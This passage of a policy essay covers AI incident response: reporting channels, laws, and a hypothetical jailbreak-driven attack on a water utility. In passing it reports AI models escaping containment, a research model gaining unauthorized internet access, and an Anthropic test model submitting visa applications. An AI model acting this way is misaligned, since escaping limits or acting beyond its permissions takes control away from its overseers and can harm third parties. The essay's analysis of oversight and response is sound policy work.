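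The existing hotlines do not inspire much confidence. The military hotline requires 48 hours' notice for a call. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after American bombs hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided in 2001. Karson and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI channel and use it for routine business, so that officials know one another before a crisis. This would help, but a government that wants to show its anger can still refuse to answer.

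They would also exclude hostile acts attributed to a state. That keeps the channel out of arguments about spying, but in the first hours nobody may know whether an intruder is a foreign government's weapon or another company's runaway experiment. The channel would be most valuable then, so officials should be able to use it before deciding who is responsible.

The federal government would also need to know that an incident had happened, but reports under the state laws go to state offices. Karson and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. They argue for starting work on the channel anyway, because it will take time to set up.

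### When the company decides

In practice, the developer usually decides first whether an event is serious. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In answers to the institute's survey, however, OpenAI said it had internal response plans with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock rota, and had recently run a live drill.

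OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

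The pause had advantages over the public procedures. OpenAI did not have to wait for an injury, prove that a catastrophe was likely or get five officials to agree. It controlled the computers, so it could act immediately. No authority could have moved as fast without OpenAI's help. With the 35-second system, the time needed to stop a model now depends mainly on how long people take to decide.

A company loses time to its competitors when it pauses, so it has a reason to wait for a very clear case. Outsiders learn about the events that led to a pause but may never hear about similar ones that didn't. OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume, even though it had already misjudged them once, after the Hugging Face breach.

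OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, which resemble the documents Ortega proposed. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, which extends the idea to models the public cannot use. If OpenAI had to show its safety cases to an outside body and report events that contradicted them, that body could judge whether the next escape was serious enough for a pause and whether the repairs were good enough to end the pause.

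## Which election features would work in an AI incident?

An outside body can't judge whether an escaped model justifies a pause until someone tells it about the escape, perhaps outside working hours. Election partnerships have already dealt with practical problems like this. How far their solutions apply to AI incidents depends on how those incidents differ from false claims about voting, and every difference has exceptions.

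### How AI incidents differ

Anyone who sees a false polling notice can flag it, but the evidence of an AI incident is often in one company's logs. Volunteers watching social media would have had nothing to find before the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders also could not have tested one of the two OpenAI models behind it beforehand because, as Arnold and Llerena note, that model was unreleased.

Outsiders do much better with models that the public can use. Anyone who asked Meta AI about both Brazilian candidates could have noticed its uneven refusals. Outside researchers also find jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many subjects, in two of four frontier models. The researchers only combined simple techniques that were already public.

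Election partnerships can also plan around a known date, which most AI incidents lack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, warns that damaging AI incidents may become "a persistent feature of the environment". Some risky moments are predictable, though, because companies know when they will release a model or start testing its hacking skills. The government may know too. A June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let officials examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Everyone could have extra staff on shift at those times. But OpenAI's agents used the German wiki for two months, so a channel that closed a week after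 each launch could easily have missed them.

The most serious difference is that some AI incidents can't be undone. A platform can remove a post, but nobody can recall stolen model weights or a published attack method. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides cases in which people lose control of an AI system by whether regaining it would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". A faster channel could help a lot if control can be regained. If it can't, the channel could only warn people who were still exposed, so most of the protection has to be in place beforehand. The recommendations to governments in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) accordingly include better security for model weights.

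Elections have irreversible harms too, such as a missed vote. An AI company can sometimes undo a problem more completely than a platform can. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can block a jailbreak for every user at once. The company loses that advantage if it publishes the weights, because people can then run their own copies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the developer cannot observe incidents in those copies, so a duty to report incidents would miss most of them.

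Election disputes are also mostly about speech, which is why government requests to platforms raise fears of censorship. Telling a company to disconnect an escaped agent doesn't restrict anyone's speech, but some other security measures do. An official who asks researchers not to publish an attack method limits what they can say, and shutting down a whole model cuts off its lawful users. A chatbot's answers about candidates are also as politically sensitive as social media posts about them. Officials should follow the election safeguards in all of these cases.

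### One Saturday under four arrangements

Suppose Larch, an invented AI developer, discovers at 9 a.m. on a Saturday that a user has bypassed its model's safeguards and used the model to help break into an American water utility. Larch's engineers think the method probably works on three rivals' models as well. Two belong to the same confidential exchange as Larch. The third, Osprey, is outside it and publishes its model's weights. The intruder has reached the utility's office computers but not its pumps, and nobody at the utility has noticed. On Monday evening, someone will post the method online.

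At hour 0, Larch is in the same position under every arrangement. Only Larch and the intruder know about the intrusion, so only Larch can decide how to respond. It can close the account, block the method on its own model, save its logs and phone the utility, but it can't stop the intruder from switching to a rival's model.

| Time | Researcher-run desk | EU-style code | Brazilian-style authority | US arrangements in December 2026 |
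|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | If Larch has called, the desk is contacting the utility and the rivals | Larch is looking for a flagger, because companies cannot send notices themselves | If Larch has called, the authority is ordering all four companies to block the method | Larch may have told the utility, two rivals and some officials, but probably no rule requires it |
| Hour 24 | Two rivals have chosen to block the method; Osprey has not replied | A flagger has sent the notice, the companies that signed the code have acted, and the regulator has a copy | The companies have blocked the method on their own servers | Two rivals have probably acted; Osprey knows only if Larch called it separately |
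| Hour 72 | The desk is warning other utilities | The regulator is asking questions, but the companies still decide | The authority has reports from the companies and cannot check all of them | Several agencies may know, with none clearly in charge |
| Day 15 | The desk is drafting a public timeline | The companies are preparing for a later audit | The authority has published its reasons and sealed the method | Larch may still not owe any state a report |

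The first two hours matter most to the utility, because its staff could still disconnect the pumps from the office network before the intruder reaches them. The rivals have until Monday evening to block the method while few people know it. By hour 72, anyone can try it on copies of Osprey's model, and no arrangement can prevent that. Other utilities can still strengthen their defences if someone has told them to. By day 15, most of the remaining work is repair and learning from the incident.

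The researcher-run desk depends entirely on Larch's willingness to call. The American researchers of 2020 opened most tickets themselves because they could read the posts, but they could not have read Larch's logs. They also relied heavily on student analysts, whereas in this incident everyone who handled the ticket would learn a working attack. Each company would make its own decision and answer to its own customers. If the desk wrongly told the utility that it was safe, the desk would lose credibility but might not be legally responsible.

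The EU's Rapid Response System is closed for most of the year, so the table assumes a version that stays open all year. Its rule on who may send notices would still be a problem, because neither the government nor the company with the evidence could send one. The companies would answer to the regulator for their mistakes, probably months later.

Only the Brazilian-style authority could force a reluctant rival to act before Monday. Its order could follow Brazil's 2026 rule on equivalent posts and cover every model with the same weakness. If the authority demanded a block so broad that water engineers lost legitimate help during the attack, it would be clearly responsible for the mistake, and the companies could appeal. But it would have to assess technical claims over a weekend, and Brazil's electoral court struggled to do that with Meta over a whole campaign.

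Responsibility is hardest to trace under the American arrangements. Larch can warn two rivals through the Frontier Model Forum and is free to warn the utility because it found the flaw itself. Rivals that learn about the flaw through the Forum may be less sure whether they can warn their own customers. California's law might not require a report even after 15 days, because nobody has been hurt, and New York's law does not take effect until January.

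Federal officials expect to hear about such incidents anyway. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the leaders of President Trump's AI task force had told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". One leader, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, was to build a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until February 2027, to settle the government's approach. It did not discuss new rules at its first official meeting. Larch therefore has good reason to call someone in Washington, but no clear public rule on what to report or how soon.

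Officials could also press Larch to withdraw its whole model on Saturday night, including from utilities that were using it to defend themselves. The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But ARI (2026), a US policy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and AI Frontiers reports that the government shut down access to a new Claude model days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. If the withdrawal turned out to be a mistake, Larch might have no written order to appeal and would have to explain the outage to its customers.

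### Which features to keep

| Feature | Would it work? | Condition it needs | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed in advance | Yes | They include the companies likely to share a flaw | Let every member warn victims as well as other members |
| Named contacts | Yes | Someone with authority to act answers at weekends | Add cloud providers and infrastructure operators |
| One intake point | Yes | It is open at all hours and passes reports on | Handle dangerous details securely, and let one report satisfy several laws |
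| Published triage criteria | Yes | An engineer on a night shift can apply them | Cover near misses and unreleased models, but keep detection methods secret |
| Separate channels for requests and orders | Yes | A law establishes who may give orders | Allow emergency orders, with a court reviewing them within days |
| Hourly deadlines | Partly | Everyone knows when the clock starts | Allow hours for a first warning and weeks for the cause |
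| Temporary activation | No, except for extra staff | The risky period has known dates | Keep the channel open all year and add people for launches and major tests |
| Outside flaggers | Partly | The problem is visible in a model that outsiders can use | Give vetted outsiders access to internal models and logs |
| Fines | Partly | A regulator can check whether the company complied | Punish concealment and late warnings, but not honest errors in early reports |
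| Public reports afterwards | Yes | Someone other than the company checks them | Publish times and decisions, but withhold the method while publishing it could still help attackers |

Named contacts would help Larch most on Saturday, and they require few resources. A call to the right person at the utility in the first hour would help more than a complete report three days later. A deadline measured in hours should therefore apply only to the warning, and the explanation can follow later.

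Published criteria are harder to get right. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later the definition of what they must report was still unsettled. She expects the same fight over definitions for AI.

The White House has kept a related set of rules secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only select companies would know how the government planned to vet models before release. Even those companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Secret triage criteria would have the same weakness, because Larch's engineer could not look them up on a Saturday morning.

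Fines worked best in Brazil when officials could see whether a post was still up. A regulator could similarly test whether a known method still works against a public model. To fine Larch for a late warning, though, it would need the company's internal records to prove when Larch found out. A penalty that depends on when a company finds a problem also favours companies that don't look very hard, so regulators would need to require a minimum level of monitoring.

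### Plans for the first 72 hours

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early draft meant to attract criticism, offers a detailed plan. In the first six hours, the company concentrates on preserving evidence. It saves logs, records which model versions were running, and writes down exactly what the model did before anyone settles on an explanation. It also pauses access where possible. A preliminary report then separates observations from inferences and includes confidence levels and any disagreements among the investigators.

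An independent evaluator would check that report, because the company has the best evidence but also commercial reasons to reach a conclusion quickly. Accountable officials would then decide which trade-offs society should accept, for example whether to halt the model. By the third day, the public might need to know whether the company had paused access, who was investigating and when to expect the next update. The technical details of an attack would go only to people who needed them.

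Most of this is consistent with the table, especially the advice to agree on channels and thresholds beforehand. The emphasis on evidence is a useful addition. Election researchers archived each post before studying it, but a post is much easier to archive than a full record of what an agent did across several computers.

The plan is less convincing on warnings. It lets officials decide whether to alert other labs and whether to give technical details to the people who maintain affected systems. In Larch's case, that could mean waiting for an official on a Saturday while the intruder moved towards the pumps. Larch should be free to warn a known victim and companies with the same flaw immediately. Officials should decide on actions that place a heavy burden on other people, such as shutting down a widely used model.

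Ortega's proposed 24-hour deadline for notifying a government agency would suit a first official report, but the utility needs to hear much sooner. Khan argues that a reporting rule needs a defined threshold, a deadline, a named recipient and protection for confidential information. All four fit the table. She also argues that any antitrust protection for information sharing between companies should be narrow. The existing protection for sharing cybersecurity information covers specific, urgent facts, such as signs of a particular attack. Larch's warning would be close to that, but a discussion of which capabilities should delay a release would not.

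Several proposals deal with who receives reports:

- O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose a clearinghouse through which developers, US agencies and other companies would share early information about dangerous capabilities. This would suit Larch well, because the warning could reach its rivals.
- FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, would have a federal agency, probably NIST, run a hub that takes reports from companies, researchers, civil society and the public. Reports could be confidential, and only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems. The hub would still need a way to tell Osprey about the attack without revealing how Larch's model works.
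- MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source system that helps outside researchers report a flaw to the right people with the right information. It has a working demo, but it can't help with evidence that outsiders never see.

### Federal coordination

The federal government already has part of an intake point. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created under the June order, collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs. It does not order repairs, and the administration had not named an agency to run it day to day when it opened in July, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts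 called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. Gold Eagle could handle a software flaw that let the intruder into the utility, but it is less clear that it would accept a jailbreak, which is a weakness in a model's behaviour.

The task force will have the wider job of coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). But CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has been absent from public discussions of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The Frontier Model Forum advises using institutions that are already good at incident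 response. CISA is an obvious candidate because a water utility is more likely to know CISA's staff than the staff of a new White House group.

Companies' existing promises to the White House do little to fill the gap. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures could help prevent an incident but would be less useful in its first few hours. Axios reported that the government's vetting framework also had no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The task force's first case was such an incident, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications.

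OpenAI's plan for a federal law has a similar weakness. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, would require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's models did the following month. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers, which could double as a contact list. None of the main federal bills had become law by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

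Faster reports alone would not be enough. The Future Society's *AI security policy* observes that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had already proposed a working group led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council, with contingency plans and stronger links between the agencies that would respond. Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would bring in companies too. These proposals fit the table's emphasis on agreements and contacts and would cost much less than a new regulator.

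If Osprey were a foreign company, Larch's warning would also have to make sense under another country's rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests first making countries' incident categories and emergency procedures compatible, without requiring them to adopt the same laws. Chatham House adds that international organisations can prepare their own protocols and use them in a crisis without waiting for a treaty between governments. Larch should still not leave the warning to governments, since it could call Osprey directly on Saturday morning if it already had the company's number.
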